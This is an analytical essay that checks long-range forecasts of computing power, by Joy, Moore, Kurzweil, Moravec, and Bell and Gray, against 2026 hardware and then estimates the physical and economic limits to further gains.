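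Solar power is a favourable case, however, because its costs kept falling. Ordinary processors are a harder test. Their performance per dollar rose roughly a hundredfold from 2000 to 2022, while a forecaster using Joy's pace would have expected a 25,000-fold gain. With the volatility of transistor prices, the lower end of the model's 95% range would have been nearly 600-fold, well above the actual gain. DRAM's higher volatility would have lowered it to about 60-fold, putting the actual gain within the range, but a forecaster in 2000 could not have known which volatility to use. Graphics processors did better over the later part of the period, which makes the failure less severe.

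Wright's law allows for a gradual slowdown. Sales of a successful product usually follow an S-curve, growing exponentially for a long time and then leveling off as the market fills. Once production stops growing, each doubling of cumulative production takes longer, and costs fall more slowly. A forecaster who relies on Wright's law therefore needs to know when production will stop growing.

*Forecasting technological progress* (Lafond, 2025) surveys a decade of work on these models at the Institute for New Economic Thinking (INET) in Oxford and ends with a research agenda. One project then in progress has since produced a method for forecasting S-curves. *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion* (Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues, 2026) uses it to forecast how much energy solar panels will supply in 2050. The central estimate is about 85,000 terawatt-hours a year, similar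 to all the useful energy the world now consumes, but the 90% range runs from 18,000 to 290,000. Even with a tested method, the range for production a quarter of a century ahead spans a factor of sixteen, and a forecast that long using Wright's law would have to add this uncertainty to the uncertainty about cost. INET Oxford is now extending the research to how quickly AI tools spread and improve.

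### Whether production lowers costs

A close link between production and cost doesn't show that making more of something makes it cheaper. Lower prices also attract more buyers, so causation may run the other way. Because production and general technical knowledge both grow steadily, researchers can't separate their effects using ordinary records.

Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, studied American arms manufacturing in the Second World War because production in that period did not follow its usual course. Military needs set demand, largely regardless of price, and production rose steeply and then dropped. They gathered 152 monthly records of labour productivity and cost data on more than 500 military products. Output of Ford's M-20 armoured car, for example, peaked at 400 units a month in September 1943 and then fell sharply, but the hours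 of labour needed for each car kept declining, roughly in line with the total number built.

Across the data, growing production experience and the passage of time each explained about half of the fall in costs, but the effect of experience varied greatly between products. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer cite Mishina's detailed study of the Boeing plant that made B-17 bombers, which found that productivity stopped growing when production was scaled down. They did not see that pattern in their wider data. Their measure of experience also picks up anything that tends to grow with production, such as spending on research, so it can't show that practice on the factory floor lowered costs.

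If the wartime result carries over to chips, the growth of computing per dollar depends partly on how much people buy. The AI boom would then be making future chips cheaper even as it raises the price of renting current ones, and a collapse in demand would slow progress. Under the generalised Moore's law, neither the boom nor a collapse would affect the rate of progress. The jump in computing per dollar that Epoch AI measured in 2025 came during a surge in production, as Wright's law would predict, but it came mainly from one new generation of chips, so it can't show which law holds for chips.

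## Long-range forecasts compared with the machines that followed

Joy and several of his contemporaries published numerical forecasts for specific dates, and enough time has passed to check most of them. By the measure most favourable to Joy, a home computer from 2026 does about 60,000 times as much arithmetic as one from 2000, but it runs a single task only about 30 times faster.

### A personal computer of 2000 and one of 2026

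When Intel launched its 933-megahertz Pentium III, Dell offered a desktop with that chip, 128 megabytes of memory, a 20-gigabyte disk and a 17-inch monitor for $2,049, IT World Canada reported. US consumer prices have nearly doubled since, so that is about $4,000 in 2026 money. That buys a desktop with something like an Intel Core Ultra 7 265K processor, 32 gigabytes of memory and an NVIDIA GeForce RTX 5080 graphics card. Memory prices moved so much during the year that no configuration is exactly typical, but the next graphics card up or down would change the arithmetic figures by less than a factor of two.

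At 933 megahertz, the older chip could perform at most 3.7 billion operations a second on 32-bit numbers. Diefendorff (1999), in *Pentium III = Pentium II + SSE*, explained that each of its new instructions handled four of these numbers, but that Intel saved silicon by processing them in two halves. The chip could start half a multiplication instruction and half an addition instruction in the same tick, which makes four operations per tick. For 8-bit whole numbers, the smallest format of the day, it could start two instructions per tick on eight numbers each, or 15 billion simple operations a second. Real programs ran slower than these peaks, and Intel's engineers Thakkar and Huff, in the journal issue that opens with Chao's *Preface* (1999), put the gain from the four-number instructions at about twofold in practice, against fourfold in theory.

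The table compares the two machines using their makers' peak figures, though the first row is an estimate. The modern machine's clock is six times faster, and each core does perhaps five times as much work per cycle.

| Measure | PC of 2000 | PC of 2026 | Gain | Growth per year | Yearly multiple needed for a millionfold by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed on a single task | 0.93 GHz | 5.5 GHz | about 30 | 14% | 13.5 |
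| Bandwidth of main memory | 1.6 GB/s | 96 GB/s | 60 | 17% | 11 |
| Size of main memory | 128 MB | 32 GB | 256 | 24% | 8 |
| Bandwidth of the fastest memory | 1.6 GB/s | 960 GB/s (graphics card) | 600 | 28% | 6 |
| 32-bit FLOP/s | 3.7 billion | 56 trillion | 15,000 | 45% | 2.9 |
| Operations per second, smallest format | 15 billion (8-bit) | 900 trillion (4-bit) | 60,000 | 53% | 2.0 |

Doubling every eighteen months would have produced about a 165,000-fold gain by 2026. The actual gain was a little over a third of that in the smallest number format, about a tenth of it in 32-bit arithmetic, and less than 0.5 percent of it by every other measure.

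More generous counting closes much of the gap. With sparsity, which skips zeros, the graphics card's peak speed doubles and the gain becomes 120,000-fold. Comparing that 4-bit speed with the old chip's 32-bit speed would give a 480,000-fold gain, but it would mix precisions, as Huang's law does. Weighting by bits, as Epoch AI's series does, reduces the gain to 30,000-fold.

The comparison also excludes the older PC's graphics chip, because ordinary programs couldn't use it for general arithmetic. Part of the 15,000-fold gain therefore comes from programs gaining access to a kind of chip that home computers already had.

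Choosing a different starting machine doesn't change the gains much. Apple (2000) advertised its new two-processor Power Mac G4s at up to 7 billion calculations per second, and starting from one of those would roughly halve the gains in arithmetic speed. IT World Canada listed a cheaper machine, a 600-megahertz Dell office computer, for $1,149 without a monitor. Adjusted for inflation, that is about $2,200 in 2026, which buys a PC with a GeForce RTX 5070 that is about 13,000 times as fast at 32-bit arithmetic.

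4-bit speed would have to double every year to reach a millionfold gain by 2030. Zheng and colleagues found that speed per dollar at the shortest available format grew by 69% a year in data-centre chips. Four more years at that rate would bring the gain to about 490,000, or just under a million with sparsity. Joy's forecast could therefore come true by 2030, but only for programs that can use numbers of 4 bits or fewer and skip half of them. At 31.3% a year, the rate that Del Sozzo and colleagues found for 32-bit arithmetic, the gain in 2030 would be about 45,000.

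In 32-bit arithmetic, home computers have already passed the 10,000-fold gain that Joy guessed might be enough to design a disease, though arithmetic may never have been the main obstacle to doing so.

### Right for the wrong reason

The projection rests on two separate claims, one about the rate of growth and one about its cause. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) attributed the growth to molecular electronics, which he expected to "become enormously lucrative within this decade". Molecular electronics never replaced lithography, the printing of circuits with light. Chipmakers moved to much shorter wavelengths and changed the shape of the transistor, but the chips in the 2026 PC are still printed silicon. Most of the gain in arithmetic came from graphics processors and shorter number formats.

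Joy had anticipated part of this in a speech of November 1995, preserved by Elon University, in which he said that 3D graphics hardware was improving about a thousandfold every ten years, faster than ordinary processors. That rate was too high. NVIDIA's data-centre chips doubled their 32-bit speed every 1.67 years from the mid-2000s, which is about 60-fold a decade. But he had identified the right kind of hardware, five years before he attributed the expected gains to molecular electronics.

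Others before him had predicted a machine correctly but been wrong about how it would work. *The Revolution Yet to Happen* (Bell and Gray, 1997), a forecast of computing to 2047 by two Microsoft researchers, gives two examples. Charles Babbage foresaw the digital computer but planned to build it from gears. In 1945 Vannevar Bush described a linked library much like the web but expected to store it on dry photographic film. Bell and Gray concluded that a forecaster's vision may be clear while his grasp of the technology is "probably completely wrong".

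The inventor and forecaster Ray Kurzweil built a general theory on the idea that if many routes lead to the same result, the failure of one need not matter. In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) argued that when a technology nears its limits, the pressure to find a successor grows, and the successor starts a new curve of improvement. Transistors replaced vacuum tubes in this way, and integrated circuits later replaced individual transistors. On this view, forecasters can predict the overall curve without knowing which device will come next.

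Which programs benefited, however, depended on how computing power grew. Circuits thousands of times smaller, as Joy imagined, could have enlarged memory and shortened the path of every signal, which might have helped almost any program. Parallel chips help only work that can be split into pieces, so the figures in the table range from 30 to 60,000. A forecaster could have predicted that spread by knowing how growth would continue, but not by extending the curve alone. For single-task speed, Joy's published forecast was less accurate than the view he had just abandoned, that progress might run out by about 2010.

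In a talk, Kurzweil (2007) named three-dimensional molecular computing as the next stage and said that a circuit based on nanotubes (tiny cylinders of carbon) would reach the market the following year. Nanotube processors still haven't displaced silicon. Dan Luu, an engineer who followed the chip industry's roadmaps at the time, argues in *Futurist predictions* (2022) that Kurzweil relied on the shape of the curve without examining the mechanism behind it. By Luu's account, when Kurzweil made the forecast, chip engineers expected the end of Dennard scaling so widely that undergraduate courses covered it.

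### Moore's two forecasts

Gordon Moore's narrower predictions were more accurate. In 1965 he observed that the number of components on the most economical chip had doubled every year, and he expected this to continue for a decade, reaching about 65,000 components in 1975. The densest memory chips of 1975 held tens of thousands, a rise of roughly a thousandfold, so his forecast was within about a factor of two.

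In 1975 Gordon Moore predicted that growth in the number of components per chip would slow to a doubling every two years from about 1980. Intel's 8086 processor of 1978 had 29,000 transistors, and NVIDIA's H100 of 2022 has 80 billion. That is 21.4 doublings in 44 years, or one every 2.06 years. The capacity of memory chips grew faster at first. According to the dates in Bell and Gray, it rose from about a thousand bits in 1972 to 64 million in 1996, which is sixteen doublings at eighteen months each.

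It helped Moore that he forecast a quantity engineers were deliberately increasing, whereas Joy forecast "power", which also depends on many other things. The industry also planned around Moore's law. Luu recalls companies racing to beat a shared roadmap that was indexed to the law, so the forecast was partly self-fulfilling.

Moore's predictions were less reliable when they concerned things other than transistor counts. Bell and Gray report that he once predicted chips would keep their standard package and 5-volt supply. Designers then spent two decades lowering the voltage, as Dennard scaling required. By 1997, Moore was unwilling to forecast growth beyond 2010.

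### A brain's worth of computing for $1,000

Joy thought a millionfold gain would be "sufficient to implement the dreams of Kurzweil and Moravec", meaning machines with the computing capacity of a human brain. A million times the Dell's peak is about 4 × 10^15 operations per second. It is unclear whether that is enough, because there is no settled estimate of the brain's capacity.

Hans Moravec, the roboticist whose formula Nordhaus used, estimated that a computer would need about a billion instructions per second to match the processing of edges and motion by the retina, the layer of nerve cells at the back of the eye. The brain is about 100,000 times as large, which gives 10^14 instructions per second. Kurzweil multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and by 200 calculations per second on each connection, to get 2 × 10^16. In an interview published as *Kurzweil, Ray*, he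 gave a range of 10^14 to 10^16, and by his 2024 book *The Singularity Is Nearer* he had settled on 10^14. Bell and Gray adopted Peter Cochrane's figure of 10^15.

In 2026, about $2,000 has the buying power that $1,000 had in 1999, and it is enough for a PC with an RTX 5070. The card's tensor cores do about 1.2 × 10^14 operations per second at 16 bits. The table extends this figure at 40.8% a year, the 16-bit growth rate given by Del Sozzo and colleagues.

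| Operations per second assumed for the brain | Who used the figure | When $1,000 in 1999 money buys it |
|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | Moravec, 1988 | about 2017 |
| 10^14 | Moravec, 1998; Kurzweil, 2024 | about 2026 |
| 10^15 | Bell and Gray | about 2032 |
| 10^16 | Kurzweil, 2005 | about 2039 |
| 2 × 10^16 | Kurzweil, 1999 | about 2041 |

Moravec's forecasts did well by his own standard. In 1988 he expected a $1,000 machine to reach 10^13 operations per second by 2030, and gaming PCs did so about thirteen years early. Ten years later he raised the target tenfold and expected cheap machines to meet it in the 2020s. Gaming PCs now meet it at 16-bit precision, but at 32-bit precision, which is closer to the general-purpose instructions he was counting, they reach about a third of the target and should meet it around 2030.

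Kurzweil's dates were too early. In Edge's *The Singularity*, he said that $1,000 of computing would match the brain's 2 × 10^16 calculations per second in about twenty years. Computerwoche's *Ray Kurzweil it will be everything* lists a later timetable, with 10^16 in 2020 and a thousand brains' worth in 2030. *Halfway to the Singularity* finds that even by Kurzweil's own data, $1,000 in 2023 bought about a hundredth of the computing power he had forecast.

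The 1999 book also predicted that a machine with the computing capacity of a human brain would cost about $6,000 in 2019, in that year's dollars. *Kurzweil's Bad Predictions About 2019* (2019) overstates the miss when it concludes that Kurzweil was wrong by a factor of about 1,000. It bases this on an Apple iMac Pro that cost over $10,000 and managed 11 trillion operations a second. But $6,000 would have bought a PC with four of NVIDIA's best gaming cards, whose combined peak was about 370 times below the forecast at 32 bits and about 46 times below it at 16 bits. Even a 46-fold shortfall is a large error, equal to about eleven years of progress at 40.8% a year.

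Kurzweil's defenders can see success in similar data. *Super exponential versus exponential growth in compute price* adds AMD's RX 7600, a cheap gaming card from 2023, to his chart of the twentieth century and finds that the trend has "persisted essentially unabated". At its launch price of $269, the card gave about 8 × 10^13 operations per second for $1,000, which is again about a hundredth of 10^16. Both readings are possible because the chart spans about twenty factors of ten, so a hundredfold error hardly shows on it, though such an error matters greatly to anyone who needs to know what $1,000 will buy in a given year.

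Kurzweil's forecasts also assumed that growth would speed up. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* sets out his argument that by the early 2030s the world would spend a trillion dollars a year on computing and get at least 10^26 operations per second for it, or at least 10^17 per $1,000. To reach that from the 2026 level, the computing power that $1,000 buys would have to triple every year for six years.

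The predicted date for matching the human brain depends as much on the estimate of the brain's computing power as on the hardware. Kurzweil's estimate fell by a factor of 200 between 1999 and 2024, which makes the date about fifteen years earlier. A forecast is hard to prove wrong when the forecaster can revise the target that much after the fact, and the hardware record cannot show which estimate is right.

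### How Kurzweil and his critics keep score

Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* described life in 2009 in enough detail for several people to grade its predictions, and their grades differed widely.

| Scorer | Predictions | Judged right | Judged wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, January 2010 | 108 | 94% | 3% |
| Kurzweil, October 2010 | 147 | 86% | 2% |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 172 | 42% | 46% |
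| Armstrong's second group | 172 | 30% | 57% |
| Luu | A list on Wikipedia | 7% | – |

The January figures appear in IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism*, a critique by the science journalist John Rennie. Kurzweil counted predictions as right even if he called them only essentially correct, meaning they would come true within a few years. Stuart Armstrong, who ran the volunteer assessment in *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), counted those marked true or weakly true. Luu's 7% comes from a different list of predictions, so it doesn't directly contradict the other figures.

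Some of the disagreement is about dates. Kurzweil had predicted a supercomputer with 20 petaFLOPS (20 million billion operations per second) by 2009. He counted this as nearly right because IBM was building one for 2012, and he complained that critics treated an error of a few years as absurd. By his own account, IBM's machine would be almost eight times as fast as the world record holder of late 2010. Because computing speed grows so fast, the same error can be described as three years in timing or as a severalfold overestimate of speed, and a forecaster can choose whichever sounds smaller.

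Some of the disagreement over the forecasts comes from their wording. Kurzweil had said that three-dimensional chips would be in common use by 2009, and maintained that they were. IEEE Spectrum cited a market survey that expected them to reach only 25% of the memory market and 6% of the rest by 2015. Stacked memory later became essential to AI chips, so the prediction was right about the direction but perhaps a decade early.

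The count also depends on how a scorer divides the text. Armstrong's list separated the claim that intelligent roads were in use for long-distance travel from the remark that local roads were still mostly conventional. One volunteer marked the first false and the second true, which gave Kurzweil 50% for the passage even though its only bold claim had failed. Predictions that all depend on faster chips also tend to succeed or fail together, so 147 such predictions amount to far fewer than 147 independent tests.

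Armstrong's assessment is the most trustworthy of these because he used several outside judges and published the raw data. The judges were amateurs, and some may not have known about products that already existed. Still, the score of 30% to 42% they gave Kurzweil's predictions is respectable for detailed claims ten years ahead. Armstrong called Kurzweil an acceptable forecaster with very poor self-assessment. Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 did worse, with volunteers later judging about half of them plainly false.

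Other futurists also grade their own forecasts generously. *More on technological forecasting accuracy* describes one who rated 66% of his forecasts correct and another 22% essentially correct.

### Bell and Gray's floor and ceiling

Bell and Gray, unlike the others, gave a range. In 1997 processors, storage and networks were improving by 60% a year. If that lasted until 2047, they wrote, computers would be 10 billion times more powerful, but the "safe" prediction was at least 100,000 times. A 100,000-fold increase over those fifty years requires growth of only 26% a year. They had noticed that the price of a complete computer fell by only about 20% a year, while the chips inside it improved much faster. At that rate, a dollar buys 25% more each year and 70,000 times more after fifty years. The cautious forecast was therefore close to what buyers of complete computers had been getting.

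A good PC of 1997 had a 300-megahertz Pentium II, which did about one floating-point operation per tick. The 2026 desktop is about 190,000 times as fast in 32-bit arithmetic. On this measure it has passed the forecast's floor 21 years early, though the 60% path would have reached 830,000 times by now. Memory has grown about a thousandfold from a typical 32 megabytes, slightly more than the 800-fold growth that the floor's pace implies for 2026. Single-task speed has risen roughly 90-fold, well below that pace.

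Some of their nearer forecasts were too optimistic and others too cautious. Relying on the industry's roadmap, they expected 8-gigabyte memory chips by 2010, but the largest in ordinary use in 2025 held 4 gigabytes. They also expected processors to run 15 billion instructions a second by 2010, which six-core desktop chips of that year could exceed. They also calculated how fast a computer would have to be to render *Toy Story* at the speed an audience watches it. Each frame had taken seven hours on a computer running 165 million instructions a second, so rendering 24 frames a second required a machine 605,000 times faster, at 100 trillion operations a second. They didn't expect such a machine until about 2030, but NVIDIA's RTX 5090, a gaming card, passed 100 trillion 32-bit operations a second in 2025.

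In 1975 Bell forecast that a million-dollar shared computer with eight megabytes of memory would sell for $8,000 in 1997. He and Gray called the forecast accurate, and it implies that the price fell 20% a year for 22 years. But Bell did not foresee that cheap mass production would lead to sales of 100 million personal computers a year. He judged that his hardware forecasts were usually too cautious and his software forecasts too hopeful. In 1960, for example, he predicted that useful progress in speech recognition would take twenty years, and it took nearly twice as long.

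### The forecasts nobody remembers

These five records are not a fair sample of forecasts, because people still read Moore for being right and Joy for being alarming. Bell and Gray found some less accurate predictions. A panel of experts assembled for the US Navy in 1969 expected computers to interpret simple spoken sentences by 1975, and voice input and output to be in common use by 1978 "at the latest". In 1962 the engineer Camras predicted a pocket memory holding 10^20 bits within fifty years, a capacity that Bell and Gray thought out of reach even in 2047.

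Selecting only the successful forecasts can produce an impressive record without any skill. Suppose twenty people in 2000 had guessed growth rates spread evenly between 20% and 80% a year. Their figures for 2026 would have run from about 110-fold to more than four millionfold. One guess would have been close to the actual growth in 32-bit speed and another to the growth in memory size, and both people could now present their guesses as evidence of skill. Luu found that poor forecasters pick out the few of their own predictions that came true and use them to promote the next set.

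The five forecasts were also not made independently. Joy drew on Kurzweil and Moravec, Kurzweil charted Moravec's data, and Bell and Gray thanked Myhrvold for his ideas. The four forecasts other than Moore's depended largely on the trend he had identified, so all four would have failed together if chip progress had stopped in 2005.

The cases can't give a success rate, and systematic hindcasts are a much better guide to the margin of error. Case studies can show how forecasts go wrong, and *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) uses Kurzweil's record and four others for this purpose. A few examples can also refute a sweeping claim. Long-range forecasts of computing don't always overshoot, since hardware passed both Moravec's 1988 forecast and the floor set by Bell and Gray more than a decade ahead of schedule.

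## Physical and economic limits

Physics and factory costs limit how far computing can improve, but forecasts that extend a past trend include no such limit. Conventional chips can probably become a few hundred times more energy-efficient, which is seven to nine doublings. Another millionfold rise from the machines of 2026 would take twenty doublings.

### Landauer's bound

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, worked out a minimum energy cost for computing. Many logic operations lose information. An AND gate, for example, gives 1 only if both its inputs are 1, so a 0 could have come from any of three pairs of inputs. Landauer, in *Irreversibility and Heat Generation in the Computing Process*, argued that a machine can't discard information like this without giving off heat. Erasing one bit takes at least

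E = kT ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10^−23 joules per kelvin), T is the temperature in kelvins and ln 2 is about 0.69. At 300 kelvins, a warm room, this is 2.9 × 10^−21 joules. One joule could therefore erase at most 3.5 × 10^20 bits, as *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) calculates.

Present chips use far more energy than the Landauer minimum. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) estimates that a modern logic gate gives off 1,000 to 1 million times that minimum each time it switches. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) lists gate energies that imply a larger gap, of 35,000 to 35 million times.

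The bound applies to each bit erased, so comparing it with chip performance requires a guess at how many bits an arithmetic operation erases. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) assumes about ten for 8-bit numbers, which gives a ceiling of 3 × 10^19 operations per joule. That is about three million times the present 10^13, or 21.5 doublings.

Ten erasures is a very low figure. Ho and colleagues estimate that even a 4-bit multiplier switches at least 30 transistors, and an 8-bit one has roughly four times as many. They also note that a circuit needs 10 to 100 times the minimum energy to store a bit reliably. Both corrections together shrink the gap from three million to between 3,000 and 30,000, or 11 to 15 doublings. So Landauer's bound allows another millionfold gain only if engineers can compute with far fewer erasures than ordinary circuits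 make.

### The energy cost of wires

Moving data takes more energy than calculating with it. The table gives Ho and colleagues' figures in femtojoules (10^−15 joules).

| Operation | Energy (femtojoules) |
|---|---|
| Erasing a bit at Landauer's minimum | 0.000003 |
| Switching a logic gate | 0.1–100 |
| One 16-bit arithmetic operation | 150 |
| Sending a bit across a chip | 600 |
| Reading a bit from DRAM | 5,000 |

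Fetching a 16-bit number from DRAM therefore takes about 500 times as much energy as using it once.

A chip uses energy to charge a wire whenever the wire's signal changes. The energy per arithmetic operation is the capacitance per unit length multiplied by the wire length, the number of wires and the square of the voltage. At 0.7 volts, a wire 240 nanometres long, typical for one transistor in a recent chip, takes about 8,000 times Landauer's minimum. Making wires thinner hardly helps, because their capacitance per centimetre stays about the same while their resistance rises and slows the signal.

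Ho and colleagues, of Epoch AI, set a plausible range for each quantity at the limit of conventional technology.

| Quantity | Recent chips | At the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Wire capacitance (picofarads per cm) | 2 | 0.2–2 |
| Wire length per transistor (nanometres) | 240 | 12.5–190 |
| Voltage | 0.7 | 0.1–0.6 |
| Switches per 4-bit operation | – | 30–3,000 |

They drew values at random from these ranges many times and added the energy used by the transistors to that used by the wires, which gave a central estimate of 4.7 × 10^15 4-bit operations per joule. A multiplier's size grows with the square of the number of bits, so they divided by 16 to get a limit for 16-bit work, which is 207 times the efficiency of NVIDIA's H100. The standard deviation is a factor of five, so the room for improvement could easily be 40-fold or 1,000-fold. The ranges are also judgements. If every wire value were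 at its most favourable, charging a wire would take slightly less energy than Landauer's minimum for erasing a bit, which is implausible.

NVIDIA's later B200 draws about 1,000 watts and does about 10^16 4-bit operations a second. By Ho and colleagues' estimate, its energy efficiency could still rise about 130-fold at 16 bits and 470-fold at 4 bits. The second figure is larger because chips have gained less from shorter numbers than the theory allows. Going from 4 bits to 1 could in principle improve efficiency another 16-fold, or four doublings, but only for programs that still work with 1-bit numbers.

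Other researchers see much less room for improvement. Sandia (2023), a US government laboratory, put conventional chips only about a factor of ten from their low-level energy limit, in slides arguing for a rival technology. *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives a floor of about 100 femtojoules per operation. The B200 already reaches that level at 4 bits, so the figure can't be a general floor.

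The energy efficiency of chips has doubled about every 2.7 years since 2000, according to Ho and colleagues. At that pace, it would reach their central estimate of the physical limit in the 2040s.

### How small transistors can get

An older forecast, Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance*, modelled GPU speed as depending on transistor size and the number of cores. Using data on 1,948 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021, it extended both trends until transistors reached about 0.7 nanometres, roughly the size of a silicon atom, and cores could not get any simpler. It projected that progress would stop sometime between 2027 and 2035, at 10^14 to 10^15 32-bit operations a second. NVIDIA's RTX 5090 passed the lower figure in 2025, and reaching the upper one would take a little over three more doublings.

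The dates are doubtful because the forecast used the "process size" in a manufacturing generation's name in place of the transistor's real size. Always Be Curious' *Decoding imec's new industry roadmap for Logic innovation* (2026) explains that nothing on a "2-nanometre" chip measures two nanometres. Such a chip's transistor gates are about 48 nanometres apart. The model also left out chips with several layers of transistors.

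The 2026 roadmap from imec, a Belgian research institute that works with the main chipmakers, is a better guide. It gives the spacing of the gates and the height of a standard cell, the small block designers use to build logic. Multiplying the two gives an approximate area per cell. The dimensions below come from Tom's Hardware's *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038*.

| Generation | Expected | Gate spacing (nm) | Cell height (nm) | Density (N2 = 1) |
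|---|---|---|---|---|
| N2 | 2026 | 48 | 132 | 1.0 |
| A14 | 2028 | 45 | 115 | 1.2 |
| A10 | 2030–31 | 42 | 98 | 1.5 |
| A7 | 2033 | 42 | 80 | 1.9 |
| A5 | 2035–36 | 42 | 64 | 2.4 |
| A3 | 2038 | 39 | 50 | 3.2 |

That is 1.7 doublings in twelve years, or one every seven years, compared with one every two years under Moore's law. In a 2024 talk published by SemiWiki, an analyst at the research firm TechInsights put the practical limit at about 1,500 million transistors per square millimetre, against fewer than 300 million at the time. Reaching that limit would take 2.3 doublings.

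Whole chips will gain less density than their logic does. TechInsights' measurements show that logic fills slightly less than half of a typical advanced chip, and on-chip memory slightly less than a third. *The pace of progress 4 years later*, Veedrac's review of his own optimistic case from 2021, reports that memory density will rise by less than 20% in the 2-nanometre generation, after a long stall. If logic shrinks as imec expects, memory halves in area and the rest stays the same size, a chip of a given area will hold about twice as much circuitry by 2038.

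Roadmap dates also slip. An earlier imec roadmap put the A2 generation in 2036, according to Bits&Chips' *Imec's new roadmap extends to the angstrom age*, while the 2026 version puts it around 2041. However, TrendForce's *TSMC A14 Validation Nears 90% of Target* (2026) reports that the chipmaker TSMC plans to start mass production of A14 in 2028, the year imec expects.

Making chips larger won't do much to lower the cost of computing. Lithography machines can print at most about 860 square millimetres at a time, and the H100 already covers 814. NVIDIA gets round this by joining two large chips in each B200, but the buyer pays for both. Heat also limits how tightly transistors can be packed. Now that Dennard scaling has ended, a chip with three times as many transistors in the same area gets hotter unless designers slow it down or leave parts of it idle.

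### Factories and the cost of a transistor

Smaller transistors lower the cost of computing only if the price of a silicon wafer rises more slowly than the number of transistors on it. *Foundry Economics in the AI Age* (Bajarin, 2026) estimates that a factory able to process 50,000 wafers a month cost about $16 billion for TSMC's 5-nanometre generation and costs $28 billion to $30 billion for the newest generations. Chipmakers used to reuse 60% to 70% of their equipment from one generation to the next, but new transistor designs have made much of it obsolete. An extreme-ultraviolet lithography machine costs about $200 million, and the latest type costs nearly twice that.

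Google's Milind Shah concluded that the cost per transistor stopped falling with the 28-nanometre generation of 2012, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chips aren't getting cheaper to make*. PC Gamer's *Google says per-transistor chip costs stopped getting cheaper 10 years ago* questioned this, and wafer prices give some reason for doubt. NVIDIA's GM200 graphics chip of 2015 had 8 billion transistors made at 28 nanometres, while its AD102 of 2022 has 76 billion in almost the same area. HWCooling's *TSMC's 1.6nm chips will be unprecedentedly expensive* reports that a wafer cost less than $5,000 in the GM200's day and up to $20,000 for the 3-nanometre generation, which is newer than the AD102's. Even at $20,000 a wafer, the AD102's transistors would be cheaper than the GM200's unless the older wafers cost less than about $2,100. That is possible, since $5,000 is only an upper limit. It is more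 likely that the cost per transistor did fall after 2012, though much more slowly than before.

The evidence for a rise in the cost per transistor since then is stronger. HWCooling reports a price of about $30,000 for a 2-nanometre wafer and perhaps $45,000 for the A16 generation that follows. The wafer price rises by at least half from 3 to 2 nanometres, so a transistor gets cheaper only if density rises by more than the price does, and TechInsights calls the increase in density modest. Bajarin estimates that a billion transistors on a large AI chip cost $5.40 at 5 nanometres and will cost about $11 at A16. He is more confident of the direction than of the exact figures, which come from a private model. TechInsights expects the cost per transistor to rise at 2 nanometres, fall at A14 and rise when makers first stack transistors, with a modest reduction overall.

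Transistor costs have little effect on the price of the AI chips on sale in 2026. Epoch AI's *NVIDIA's B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* attributes less than 15% of the chip's production cost to the processor silicon and about 80% of its selling price to NVIDIA's margin. The price is therefore about $32,000, and doubling the cost of every transistor would add at most 3% to it. If competition cut the margin to 50%, the price would fall to $12,800, a one-time gain of 1.3 doublings in computing per dollar.

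### How many doublings remain

Electricity limits how cheap computing can get, even if hardware becomes free. Ho and colleagues calculate that an H100 bought for $30,000 uses about $3,000 of electricity over five years. Free hardware would therefore make its computing only 11 times cheaper. If energy efficiency also improved 207-fold, computing would be about 2,300 times cheaper at constant electricity prices.

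| Estimate | What improves | Gain left | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| imec, to 2038 | Logic density | 3.2 | 1.7 |
| TechInsights | Transistor density | 5 | 2.3 |
| Sandia | Low-level energy efficiency | 10 | 3.3 |
| Ho and colleagues | 16-bit operations per joule | 207 | 7.7 |
| The same, with free hardware | Computing per dollar, including electricity | 2,300 | 11.2 |
| Forethought, at Landauer's bound | 8-bit operations per joule | 3 million | 21.5 |
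| Another millionfold | – | 1 million | 20 |

The rows overlap, since denser chips are one way to save energy, so the doublings can't be added together.

On these figures, Joy's original projection is within reach, since home computers need only about four more doublings to complete the millionfold rise in the shortest number formats. Another millionfold rise after 2026 would be harder because of the power required. A gaming PC's graphics card draws about 360 watts. A card a million times as fast, even if it were 207 times as efficient, would draw 1.7 megawatts, enough for more than a thousand American homes.

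### Stacked chips, light and reversible circuits

Optimists expect new kinds of hardware to raise these limits. The US government's EES2 initiative aims for a thousandfold gain in efficiency over two decades, according to IEEE SusTech (2024). This goal, equivalent to ten doublings, is at the optimistic end of Ho and colleagues' range. Epoch AI cites a 2020 estimate by Ajeya Cotra that computing could become about a millionfold cheaper than it was that year before levelling off. Conventional chips could not achieve that reduction without much cheaper electricity.

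Stacking is the most advanced of the proposals. Memory makers already sell stacked DRAM, and imec expects chipmakers to start placing one transistor on top of another around 2033. imec's *Advancing the development of monolithic CFETs* describes working devices in the laboratory, and TrendForce reports that TSMC has shown a test circuit of about 1,000 stacked transistors. An H100, by comparison, has 80 billion unstacked transistors. imec's 1.7 doublings already include the gain from stacking transistors. Stacking many layers of logic could add far more density, but four years after proposing it, Veedrac still judged it too speculative to score. Each extra layer also adds manufacturing cost and gives off heat that has to escape through the other layers.

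Optical links carry data as light, which takes less energy than copper over longer distances. NVIDIA's 2026 Rubin platform includes a network switch with built-in optical connections, according to Wccftech, and imec expects optical links inside the chip package around 2030. They reduce the energy needed to move data between chips, but not the energy used by the short wires within an arithmetic circuit.

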